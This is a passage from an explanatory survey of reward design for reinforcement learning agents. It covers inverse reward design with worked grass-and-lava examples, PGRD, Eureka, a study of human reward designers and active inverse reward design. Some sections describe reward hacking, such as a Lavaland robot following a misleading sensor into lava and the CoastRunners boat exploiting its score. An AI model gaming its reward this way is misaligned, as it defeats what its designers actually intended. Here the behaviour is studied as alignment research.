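Averaging the features of all trajectories, weighted by these probabilities, gives φ̃, the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. If the true weights are w, the true value of that behaviour is w·φ̃, which the designer wants to be high.

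A perfect designer would always choose the proxy with the highest w·φ̃. A fallible one chooses better proxies more often:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The number β sets how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing a proxy. With β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best one. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

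Bayes' rule then reverses the direction. The probability of a candidate w, given the proxy, is proportional to its prior probability P(w) times the chance that a designer who wanted w would have written that proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

This is the posterior, the agent's belief about the true objective after it has taken the proxy into account.

Z(w) is the hard part to compute. For each term of the sum, the agent has to solve a planning problem to work out how a robot with that proxy would behave in the training environment, and there may be infinitely many proxies. Bayesian calculations can often drop a constant that is the same for every candidate, but Z can't be dropped because it depends on w.

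The two normalising constants are easy to confuse. One peer reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), whose comments NIPS published, suspected that the sum ran over the wrong variable, and changed the score after a clarification. Mindermann and colleagues separate the two constants. Normalising over possible true rewards needs no extra planning, whereas normalising over proxies needs a policy for each one. They save some work by storing the behaviour each proxy leads to, which doesn't depend on the true reward.

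### Grass, lava and two routes

Suppose that during training a robot can reach its target in 6 steps by going around a patch of grass, or in 4 steps by going across it, with 3 of those steps on grass. Each step has a reward of −1. A square of grass adds either a further −1 or nothing, and a square of lava is worth either +10 or −10. The robot starts by giving all four combinations equal probability, and β = 1.

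To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the designer could write only two proxies, one that always leads the robot round and one that always leads it across. The designer chose the first.

Going round is worth −6 whatever grass costs. Going across is worth −7 if grass costs 1 and −4 if it costs nothing. The chance that the designer would choose the proxy that leads round is therefore

- e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) = 0.731 if grass costs 1, and
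- e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.119 if grass costs nothing.

The probability that grass carries a penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119) = 0.86. Neither training route touches lava, so its value cancels out of the calculation, and the probability that lava is harmful stays at 0.5.

Both fractions have the same numerator, e⁻⁶, because the route the robot took has no grass on it. The robot therefore learns about grass only from the denominator, Z, which includes the route the designer rejected.

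A higher β makes the robot more confident that grass is undesirable. It assigns this a probability of 0.54 with β = 0.1 and 0.98 with β = 2. Changing β does not affect its belief about lava, because even a perfect designer would have had no reason to think about lava.

In the test, the robot can take a 4-step route that touches lava once or a 6-step route that avoids it. Neither route has grass.

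| Grass | Lava | Belief before | Belief after | 4-step route | 6-step route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 | −10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −14 | −6 |
| Costs 1 | +10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +6 | −6 |
| Free | −10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −14 | −6 |
| Free | +10 | 0.25 | 0.07 | +6 | −6 |

A planner that maximises expected value averages over the rows, getting −4 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so it crosses the lava. A planner that considers only the worst case compares −14 with −6 and takes the long route.

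These conclusions depend on which environment the designer wrote the proxy for. Suppose the designer had instead used the test map for training, could have chosen a proxy that led the robot along either route, and chose one that led it across the lava. If lava were worth −10, the probability of that choice would be only about 1 in 3,000, so the robot should conclude that lava is almost certainly good. A proxy that ignores lava gives no evidence about it if the training map had none, but is strong evidence that lava is acceptable if the designer watched the robot drive through it. A designer can also write a separate proxy for each of several training environments, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the same model of the designer to each one.

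### Two ways round the sum

With two proxies, Z has two terms. For realistic cases Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

One approximation is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan with each of them, and add up the results as if they were the full set. "Inverse Reward Design" reports that including the candidate w itself in the sum helped. The example suggests why. If every sampled proxy led round the grass, the robot would never consider the route across, and its belief about grass would stay at 0.5. Adding the best behaviour for each candidate brings that route back, because a designer who didn't mind grass would want it, and the belief rises to 0.81.

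The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the trajectories the robot could take in training, raised to the power β. This gives a formula that researchers already used for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's reward by watching them perform a task. The robot plans in the training environment with the proxy as its reward and computes the average features φ̃ of the resulting trajectories. It then runs the existing method as if it had watched β expert demonstrations with those features, where β is larger the more the robot trusts the designer.

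Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning requires a person to perform the task. In inverse reward design, the person instead writes a reward function, and the robot works out what behaviour that reward would have produced and treats it as a set of demonstrations. The number of these pretended demonstrations reflects an assumption about the designer's skill, not the amount of data collected.

In the grass example, each proxy leads to exactly one route, so the two sums are the same when β = 1. With β = 2, the robot calculates as if it had seen two demonstrations of going round. It squares the two chances to get 0.534 and 0.014, which makes its belief that grass is costly 0.97, close to the exact answer of 0.98.

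One reviewer called this interpretation a "pleasant surprise". It also shows that two proxies that lead to the same behaviour in training give the robot the same beliefs, however different their weights are. If Alice had included a penalty of 1,000 for lava in her reward but tested it only on lava-free maps, the robot would ignore the penalty. Under the paper's assumption this is correct, since her tests couldn't have shown her whether the number was sensible. But a person reading the reward function would probably infer that Alice wanted the robot to avoid lava.

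### Why uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava

The expected-value planner in the example crossed the lava even though some of the reward functions it was averaging over made lava terrible. Planning for the average of several reward functions is the same as planning with one reward function that has the average weights. Lava's average value in the example is zero, the same as under a proxy that left it out. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that, in practice, maximising expected value would not differ much from following the proxy literally.

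Hadfield-Menell accepted that crossing could be reasonable given the robot's beliefs, since unknown ground might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. Most people feel that the robot should go round because they think unfamiliar things are more likely to ruin a robot than to reward it, but the robot's prior doesn't include that belief. An expected-value planner would also go round if it put the probability of harmful lava above 0.6. It would do the same at even odds if harmful lava had a reward of -20 and good lava still had a reward of 10. Hadfield-Menell regards risk aversion as a way to build in this kind of knowledge without specifying the prior exactly.

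The 2017 paper therefore uses a simple form of worst-case planning. The robot samples a set of possible reward functions from its posterior, scores each trajectory by the lowest reward it gets under any of them, and picks the trajectory with the highest score.

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at this failed completely, and he took a long time to find out why. The inference depends only on comparisons between behaviours. Adding a constant to the value of every trajectory multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor, so the evidence can't determine that constant, and the sampling procedure sets it more or less at random.

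Suppose 100 is subtracted from every route's total under the reward functions in which lava is good. The short route is then worth −94 under those functions and the long one −106. Under the functions in which lava is bad, the routes are still worth −14 and −6. The worst case is therefore −94 for the short route and −106 for the long one, so the cautious robot drives through the lava. The subtraction doesn't change which route an expected-value planner picks, since it lowers the average for both routes equally.

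The solution is to choose a reference point, something that all the candidate reward functions must value equally, and to measure every trajectory against it. The choice of reference can change what the robot does, as it does in the example:

| Reference point | Worst case, 4-step lava route | Worst case, 6-step route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty route with no steps | −14 | −6 | Goes round |
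| The robot's behaviour in training | −8 | 0 | Goes round |
| The route across the lava | 0 | −12 | Crosses |
| All available routes together | About −8 | About −12 | Crosses |

The third row illustrates a warning from the paper's appendix. If the reference is one of the options, that option always scores zero, and the robot abandons it only if another is better under every reward function it considers possible. With the lava route as the reference, the robot keeps to that route because some of those reward functions make lava good.

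The paper proposes and compares three reference points. The first makes all the reward functions agree on the value of the initial state, and a very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is. The second makes them agree on the average features of the behaviour in training, so the robot tries to behave much as it did then. The third compares each trajectory with everything else the robot could do under the same reward function. With this one, the robot in the example crosses the lava, because the long route would waste 12 points if lava were good, while crossing would waste 8 if it were bad.

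The reference point determines what the robot does when it can't tell what the designer wanted. The proxy doesn't specify this behavior, so the designer has to. Hadfield-Menell concluded that "you have to say what to do in that case."

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a related worry about predictability. A text editor does exactly what its user types, while a search engine guesses what the user meant, which makes it harder to predict. For powerful AI systems, he would prefer something more like the editor. Hadfield-Menell replied that for complex tasks "often predictable means predictably bad", and that a designer can use the reference point to make behaviour predictable again. This only partly answers the objection, because the designer can predict what the robot will fall back on, but not when, unless they also know how uncertain it is.

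Designers must also choose whether the robot applies one worst-case reward function to the whole trajectory or picks the worst one at each step. Suppose the robot has sampled two functions, one in which lava is worth −10 and ice +10, and another with the values reversed. A trajectory that touches each once scores 0 under either function. If the robot picks the worst function at each step, the same trajectory scores −20, because lava and ice each count as −10. The step-by-step version was considerably more reliable in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the robot has a limited sample of reward functions, which is more likely to include a pessimistic function for each type of ground than a single function that is pessimistic about all of them.

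### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the whole method in Lavaland, a grid in which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass and lava to reach a target. The true objective is to get there quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The paper compares a robot that follows the proxy literally with robots that infer the true objective, using either approximation, and then plan for the worst case. It measures the share of runs in which the robot touches lava at least once.

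There were four conditions. In the two simpler ones, the robot has features that directly indicate the terrain:

- **Side effects.** The robot has a separate feature for lava, but no lava appears in training. Any weight on that feature would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot has no reason to trust the one in the proxy.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A proxy that relies on the second sensor sends a literal robot to the lava. The inferring robot recognises that the designer could equally well have relied on the first sensor, and heads for a target on which both agree.

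The paper compares the second condition to the boat race, where points and winning could be correlated while the designer was writing the reward and stop being correlated later. The comparison isn't exact, since the boat found the lagoon in the same game for which the researchers had chosen the reward.

The two harder conditions remove the convenient terrain features. Each square instead gives the robot 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the terrain, and no one tells it that lava exists. The designer has in mind a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The conditions differ in how the designer turns this into a proxy:

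- **Raw observations.** The designer takes 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target and fits a linear formula that predicts the reward directly from the 50 numbers.
- **Classifier features.** The designer trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the rewards to the labels.

In the two simpler conditions, the inferring robots touched lava less often than the literal one. The results were essentially the same with raw observations, even though the designer never mentioned lava and the robot had no feature for it. Many reward functions fitted the training behaviour equally well but gave different values to squares with unfamiliar numbers, so the worst-case planner avoided those squares.

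The classifier condition was much harder for every method. A classifier with three labels has to give one of them to lava, and with several lava squares on a map there is a fair chance that it will label at least one of them a target, which the literal robot then heads for. The inferring robots did worse than with raw observations because the behaviour they reason from comes from planning on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. They had to find a linear reward that roughly matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward. This condition is probably the closest of the four to Alice's original mistake, since she too wrote her reward on top of a system that recognised only the terrain she expected.

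Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the results in a bar chart without giving the values in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A reviewer asked what the error bars stood for, and the published version doesn't explain them. Another reviewer thought the toy tasks were suitable as a proof of concept but wanted to see the method tested on a real problem with a reward written by a human. In Lavaland, the researchers picked the proxies at random in the two simpler conditions and set the rewards themselves in the harder ones, so no outside designer wrote any of them.

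The comparison also can't show how much inferring the true objective and planning cautiously each contribute, because the literal robot does neither and the others do both. In theory both are necessary. A robot that infers the objective but plans for expected value crosses the lava, and one that plans cautiously without inference would treat grass and dirt as being as risky as lava.

The researchers also chose the planning method after preliminary tests on the same two kinds of features as in the simpler conditions. In those tests, the average features from training worked best as the reference point. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since a robot can usually repeat its training behaviour when only 5 percent of the ground is new. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. They acknowledge that worst-case planning has a drawback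 that Lavaland doesn't measure, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

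## Can designers know and write down what they want?

The optimal reward problem assumes that the designer can score anything the agent might do. Inverse reward design makes a weaker assumption, that designers tend to write rewards that work where they tested them, even if they never write down exactly what they want.

At the start of the thesis, Sorg assumes that a designer can compare two sequences of events and say which is better, if either is. This assumption can fail, as it did for the designer of the car on the shoulder, who may not have thought about speeding or frequent lane changes either. Sorg leaves aside the problem of finding out what a designer prefers, which researchers call preference elicitation.

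A designer can meet Sorg's assumption without writing a formula. The searches of Singh and colleagues need only one score per lifetime, and a designer who had never thought about road shoulders would probably notice the problem while watching the car and give that lifetime a lower score. But the search in the Boxes task covered more than ten million lifetimes. At that scale a program has to do the scoring, so the designer has to decide beforehand what it should count.

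### Improving a reward while the agent runs

Once a program can compute the score, it can also search for the reward. Trying every candidate is practical for a reward with three or four numbers, but not for one with hundreds. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proposed starting from a single reward and improving it during the agent's life. Their algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), suits agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take one action and then plan again. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and at every step the algorithm adjusts the weights:

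1. The agent plans with its current reward and computes Q(a), the total it expects if it starts with action a.
2. It picks an action at random, with probability proportional to exp(τQ(a)). In the experiments τ is 100, so a small lead in Q makes an action much more likely.
3. The algorithm works out how much each weight influenced that choice. For a given feature, the influence is τ times the difference between the amount of the feature in the chosen plan and the average amount across the plans for all the actions.
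4. It adds this to a running record, z, in which older choices gradually fade.
5. It takes the designer's score for the step, r, and changes each weight by α × r × z, where α is a small learning rate.

Suppose an agent is looking for hidden food and can go up or down. Its reward counts only food, and its model predicts none in either direction, so it chooses each with probability 0.5. Going up has a novelty of 0.9 and going down has a novelty of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. The agent goes up, finds food and scores 1. With α = 0.0007, a value from one of Sorg's tests, the weight on novelty rises from 0 to 0.0007 × 100 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.028. If the agent faces the same choice again with the same predictions, it will go up about 90 percent of the time.

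PGRD uses the designer's score only at step 5, and it learns only the reward weights. Sorg proved that, under some technical conditions, the weights converge, typically to a point where no small change would improve the score, though a very different reward might still be better.

Sorg tested PGRD on the bird and its worms, in a 3 × 3 grid where one move in ten goes astray. The bird could see the worm and planned between 1 and 7 steps ahead, where 7 was enough to reach any worm. Its reward started as a copy of the true objective and had a separate weight for each of the 324 combinations of situation and action. Sorg averaged the results over 130 runs of 5,000 steps. Birds at every planning depth approached the best possible score, even those that considered only their next action. When Sorg switched off the reward adjustment, which the 7-step planners did not need, the birds that planned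 fewer steps ahead did significantly worse.

He then gave the birds a map with the walls missing. They still reached the best score, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the birds that planned furthest ahead on the false map learned more slowly. A reward can specify any policy, so one with enough weights can make up for any error in the map. PGRD also found the rewards for Othello, where the player that looked 16 moves ahead averaged about 0.94 points per game against an opponent that looked 2 moves ahead. A win counted as 1 point and a draw as half a point.

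In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe existing results as "weak mitigation" of an agent's limits, meaning that rewards exist that would help the agent do better. They then nest the search for good policies inside the search for good rewards.

### Learned rewards and rewards written by language models

PGRD works through the agent's planning, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns a policy directly from experience. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to such agents, which learned to play Atari video games with neural networks. The policy learns from the game score plus an intrinsic reward, while the intrinsic reward learns from the game score alone. Its update follows the chain rule:

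∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′.

Here J is the expected game score, η is the settings of the intrinsic reward, and θ′ is the settings of the policy after its latest update. The right-hand factor measures how a change in the intrinsic reward would have altered the policy, and the left-hand factor measures how that change in the policy would have altered the score.

They tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps each, and on several simulated robots. It improved performance in most of these tasks. The Atari comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because they tried 24 combinations of two extra settings and plotted the best results, while the ordinary agent kept its standard settings.

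In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, propose the rewards. Their formal definition of the problem comes from Singh and colleagues and includes a true objective that the search only needs to be able to query. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a simulated robot's task and the source code of its environment, without any reward, and GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as computer code. The system trained an agent with each working candidate and scored the results. GPT-4 then received the best candidate and a log of how the score and each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates per task.

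The abstract reports that Eureka outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent seems to include ties, because it matches the results section's count of tasks on which Eureka did at least as well as the experts. There were 24 of these, made up of all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. The experts had one advantage, because the benchmarks' learning settings had been tuned to the experts' rewards.

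One printed example, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, includes a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As written, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and almost zero at very high speeds. A programmer would probably call this a bug, but the search would keep it if the trained hand scored well.

More recent work varies the search method. *ROOT* (2026), which is about finding rewards for robot behaviours that users specify, cites several successors to Eureka, including RF-Agent, which uses tree search, and REvolve, which uses human feedback to evolve rewards. Other researchers are building tools for people who still design rewards themselves. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) covers both tuning and learning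 rewards.

### When the score itself is wrong

All these searches depend on the score they optimise, and so does the guarantee that the best reward does at least as well as a copy of the objective.

Suppose the designer of the self-driving car scores each trip as minus the number of minutes it takes. The road takes 30 minutes and the shoulder 24. A car that plans only a short distance ahead, with a reward that copies the score, never discovers the shoulder and scores −30. An automatic search then finds and keeps a reward that leads the car onto the shoulder, where it scores −24. If the designer actually considers driving on the shoulder as bad as 20 extra minutes, that trip is worth −44 to them. They are worse off by 14, even though the score improved by 6. The designer had left the shoulder out of the score, but this mistake did no harm until the search made up for the car's short planning.

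The same could happen with a game score. Zheng and colleagues treated Atari scores as the true objective. If a designer treated the CoastRunners score that way, the resulting intrinsic reward might help the boat find the lagoon sooner.

Asking people for their preferences instead of having them write a formula doesn't remove the problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that its measure may be unreliable and could mislead the design process if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. However, people who tune a reward by hand usually watch the agent, so they may notice something the score leaves out, as the OpenAI researchers did with the boat.

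### Thirty people with a known objective

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design rewards. In their survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 other people design a reward for a modified version of the Hungry-Thirsty task, in which each life lasted only 200 steps.

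The paper calls its participants experts, although they were 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and 1 postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The designers of the ten best agents would each get a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a grid of 36 squares, so the other 18 got a grid of 16.

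Participants knew that the score was the number of steps without hunger. A reward of 1 for each of those steps and 0 for the rest would have matched the score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from that reward. Even so, 97 percent of participants shaped their rewards.

Booth and colleagues checked each submission by computing the best policy for the participant's reward and scoring that policy on the true objective. They repeated this for different placements of the food and water. A reward was valid if its best policy scored as well as the best policy for the plain reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid for every placement. The other 16 (53 percent) each had a best policy that failed at the task in at least one placement.

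The most common cause was that participants ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. P25, for example, gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode.

Suppose food and water are in opposite corners of a small grid, nine steps apart. If the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty and eats for ten steps before thirst returns, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the walk and 10 from eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Drinking for 28 steps instead earns 8.4. On about 61 percent of trips, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

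Most participants (83 percent) described ranking the conditions in this way, but only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, and that a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty would make this worse. P23 nevertheless submitted a reward with both features.

An invalid reward can still be a good one for a limited agent. The validity test uses the best policy, which a limited agent may never find. In Sorg's fishing task, for example, the reward that suited a short-lived agent penalised the food its designer valued most. But these participants weren't adjusting their rewards to suit a limited agent. Many misunderstood what their numbers would encourage the agent to do.

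The results are mixed for inverse reward design. Booth and colleagues see them as support, because eleven participants submitted rewards that were valid in some placements and not in others. But each training run drew a fresh placement, and 4 of the 12 possible placements were the harder ones, with food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents would have had about a 20 percent chance of never seeing a harder placement. Most of the eleven had therefore probably trained an agent in one and kept a reward that didn't suit it. This kind of mistake is hard to spot, because a learner that does badly in one run may just need more time. The other five participants submitted rewards that failed even in the easy placements.

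The 2017 model of the designer assumes that designers make errors at random, and make worse errors less often. But many of these participants shared a single misunderstanding, which skewed their rewards in the same way. Booth and colleagues suggest that methods that infer intent should account for such systematic errors.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works well with one learner works well with another. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 rewards and compared how the rewards ranked under different settings. They measured the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of rewards ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The agreement was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when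 the learning rate changed.

Noise probably explains part of this, since each value is based on ten agents per reward and many of the rewards may have been about equally good. But for some rewards the difference was large and persisted over 1,000 further trials. With a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise, agents went without hunger for about 6 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.99, and about 47 when it was 0.8.

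They also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards that participants had written. In five of the six pairs, the two algorithms had different best rewards. In the sixth, PPO and A2C, the best reward for both was the plain copy of the objective, so a separate reward brought them no benefit.

The researchers looked for the same effect in people's choices by studying 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy placements. They trained new agents on all of these participants' rewards, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice on at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, a reward that participant P20 discarded led to about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the one P20 submitted led to about 0.2.

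This definition of overfitting is easy to meet. A participant who tried four rewards had three discarded ones to compare on three algorithms, giving nine chances to meet it. The test also did not take into account the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. It therefore shows that the final rewards carried over poorly to other learners, but not that they were poor choices for the original one.

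The optimal reward problem predicts that different agents need different rewards. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting because researchers often use one reward both to train agents and to compare algorithms, which favours the algorithm the designer had in mind. They recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learner, just as Sorg separates U from R.

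### Rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has neither the clear score nor the four-number reward of Hungry-Thirsty. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Bradley Knox and colleagues, examined published research that used reinforcement learning to drive. For eight publications, the researchers explained how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum of features and then adjusted the weights or the features until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

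This is close to what inverse reward design assumes, since the designer stops when the behaviour in training looks good. But the method also requires information about the conditions for which the designer wrote the reward. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described its reward, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. An agent that had only the published paper would usually lack some of the information it needs to infer from the reward what the designer wanted.

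### When a goal can be written as a reward

Sorg adopts the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues worked out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty:

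- The designer can compare any two prospects, or call them equally good.
- The comparisons don't go in circles.
- If the designer prefers A to B, they still prefer A when each is mixed with the same chance of something else.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions can be written as a score for each complete history, and the designer wants the highest average score. This score is the U in the optimal reward problem.

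The last condition rules out a designer who would accept no extra risk of a crash, however small, for a faster journey. Any finite penalty for crashing implies that some amount of saved time is worth some amount of extra risk.

Breaking the score down into rewards for single steps requires a fifth condition. Let t be one step, and let A and B be two possible continuations. Without discounting, a coin toss between "t, then A" and "B" must be as good as a coin toss between "t, then B" and "A". Both gambles contain the same parts with the same chances, so they have the same expected sum. With a discount factor γ, the option that begins with t instead has probability 1/(1 + γ), and the other has probability γ/(1 + γ).

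A simple goal can break this rule. Suppose a designer wants an assistant to buy exactly one plane ticket. Let t and A both be "buy a ticket", and let B be "buy nothing". The first coin toss leads to two tickets or none, and the second always leads to one. The designer strongly prefers the second, so no fixed reward for buying a ticket can express the goal. The designer can fix this by including in the state whether the assistant already has a ticket. Buying a first ticket and buying a second then become different steps with different rewards.

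The optimal reward problem needs only the first four conditions, because U scores the whole history. PGRD and the learned intrinsic rewards also need the fifth, because they use the designer's score one step at a time. Inverse reward design can handle the ticket example, but only if someone thinks to include "exactly one ticket" among the features of a trajectory.

Meeting all five conditions guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but a designer may still fail to find it. The score in Hungry-Thirsty meets them, yet more than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study wrote an invalid reward. The optimal reward problem handles this case well, because a program could have tested the participants' rewards against the known score and rejected the bad ones. But the participants were given the objective, and Eureka got its objective from the benchmarks. Neither study tests whether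 a designer could write a reliable score for driving, the difficulty that Sorg set aside.

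## Can an agent recover the intent behind a faulty reward?

Inverse reward design is meant to help when a designer writes a faulty reward, as many participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study did. But in its first test, on a small grid, no outside designer wrote the rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named four limits that might keep the method from working elsewhere. Later researchers have tried to overcome these limits, mostly by having the agent ask for more information.

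### Four ways the inference can fail

The agent can find the true objective only if something close to it is among the candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and a weighted sum of those three amounts probably can't express what Alice wants.

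This inference can fail badly in a simpler version of the example. Suppose the robot sees only the brightness of each square, which is 0.2 for grass, 0.5 for dirt and 0.8 for lava, and every candidate reward is the brightness times a weight w. Alice's proxy shows that she prefers dirt to grass, so the robot infers that w is positive. But every positive w also gives lava a higher reward than dirt. If one route crosses dirt and another of the same length crosses lava, the robot takes the one through lava. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because all the remaining candidates rank lava above dirt.

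The 2017 model also assumes that a designer's errors are random and independent. Suppose Alice writes a separate proxy for each of three maps like the one in the grass example, and each proxy leads the robot round the grass. One such choice multiplies the odds that grass is costly by about 6, and three multiply them by about 230, which raises the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.996. This is correct if the choices are independent. But if Alice avoided the grass each time because the simulator drew it in a colour she took for mud, she made the same mistake three times, and the robot is almost certain that grass is costly when it isn't.

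Some mistakes violate the model's central assumption that a proxy reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, the best policy for participant P25's reward was to stand at the water and drink. An agent trying to infer P25's intent from that reward would compute this policy and take it as evidence that P25 wanted the agent to drink.

Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Real homes and streets contain many unfamiliar things, so a robot this cautious might do very little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

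The last limit is computation, because calculating the sum Z requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written. When Mindermann and colleagues ran the full calculation as a baseline, they had to cut the number of candidate rewards from a million to 10,000, even though no task lasted more than 20 steps. Learning a policy by trial and error takes far more computation. Zheng and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million steps, so comparing just 100 proxies this way would take 5 billion steps.

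### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

In active inverse reward design, proposed by Mindermann and colleagues, the designer answers a series of questions instead of writing one final reward. Each question is a small set of reward functions, from which the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent updates its beliefs with the 2017 formula, except that the sum Z covers only the rewards in the question.

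In the plane-ticket example, the designer's final reward showed only that she liked the $7 flight best. To find out whether she minds flying overnight, the program offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One would lead the assistant to buy the $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but she picks the reward that leads to the $8 one, so the assistant learns that she minds flying overnight.

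An agent can learn much more if it also asks how a designer ranks the options she didn't choose. If she makes no mistakes, picking the best of five rewards has only five possible results, but comparing them two at a time can give the agent their complete order, which has 120 possibilities.

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

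H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about how the designer will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the true reward. Subtracting the second term rules out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because the designer would be guessing.

Such questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. On a map without lava, two rewards that differ only in how they value lava lead to the same behaviour, so Alice would have to pick one at random. The agent's uncertainty about her answer is 1 bit, but it would still be 1 bit if the agent knew the true reward, so the agent would learn nothing from her answer. The method can learn the weight of overnight flights because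 the designer's training set included some.

Drawing a pool of only 100 proxy rewards at the start reduced the planning. There are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from 100, so the program builds each question one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. Questions built this way were as good as the best of 10,000 random ones. In another version, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets one or a few. Even with the settings that needed the most computation, choosing such a question took a few seconds on one graphics processor.

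"Active Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in two small domains. In one, the agent picks one of 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it moves around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot and cold objects and has to stay near the hot ones. After each of 20 questions, the paper measures the agent's regret, which is how far its true score falls short of the best possible score, in 100 new environments. Small questions, even when chosen at random, lead to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Large questions are better at first because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training.

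A program answered the questions in place of a human designer, using the same formula and value of β that the agent assumed when it interpreted the answers. The program's errors were therefore exactly the kind the method was designed to handle. In the main tests, the true reward was also always one of the agent's candidates.

### A separate reward for each environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* used rewards written by people. A designer who wants one reward to work in several environments often fixes the agent's behaviour in one and breaks it in another. The paper's method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The agent then multiplies the evidence from these rewards to infer a common objective.

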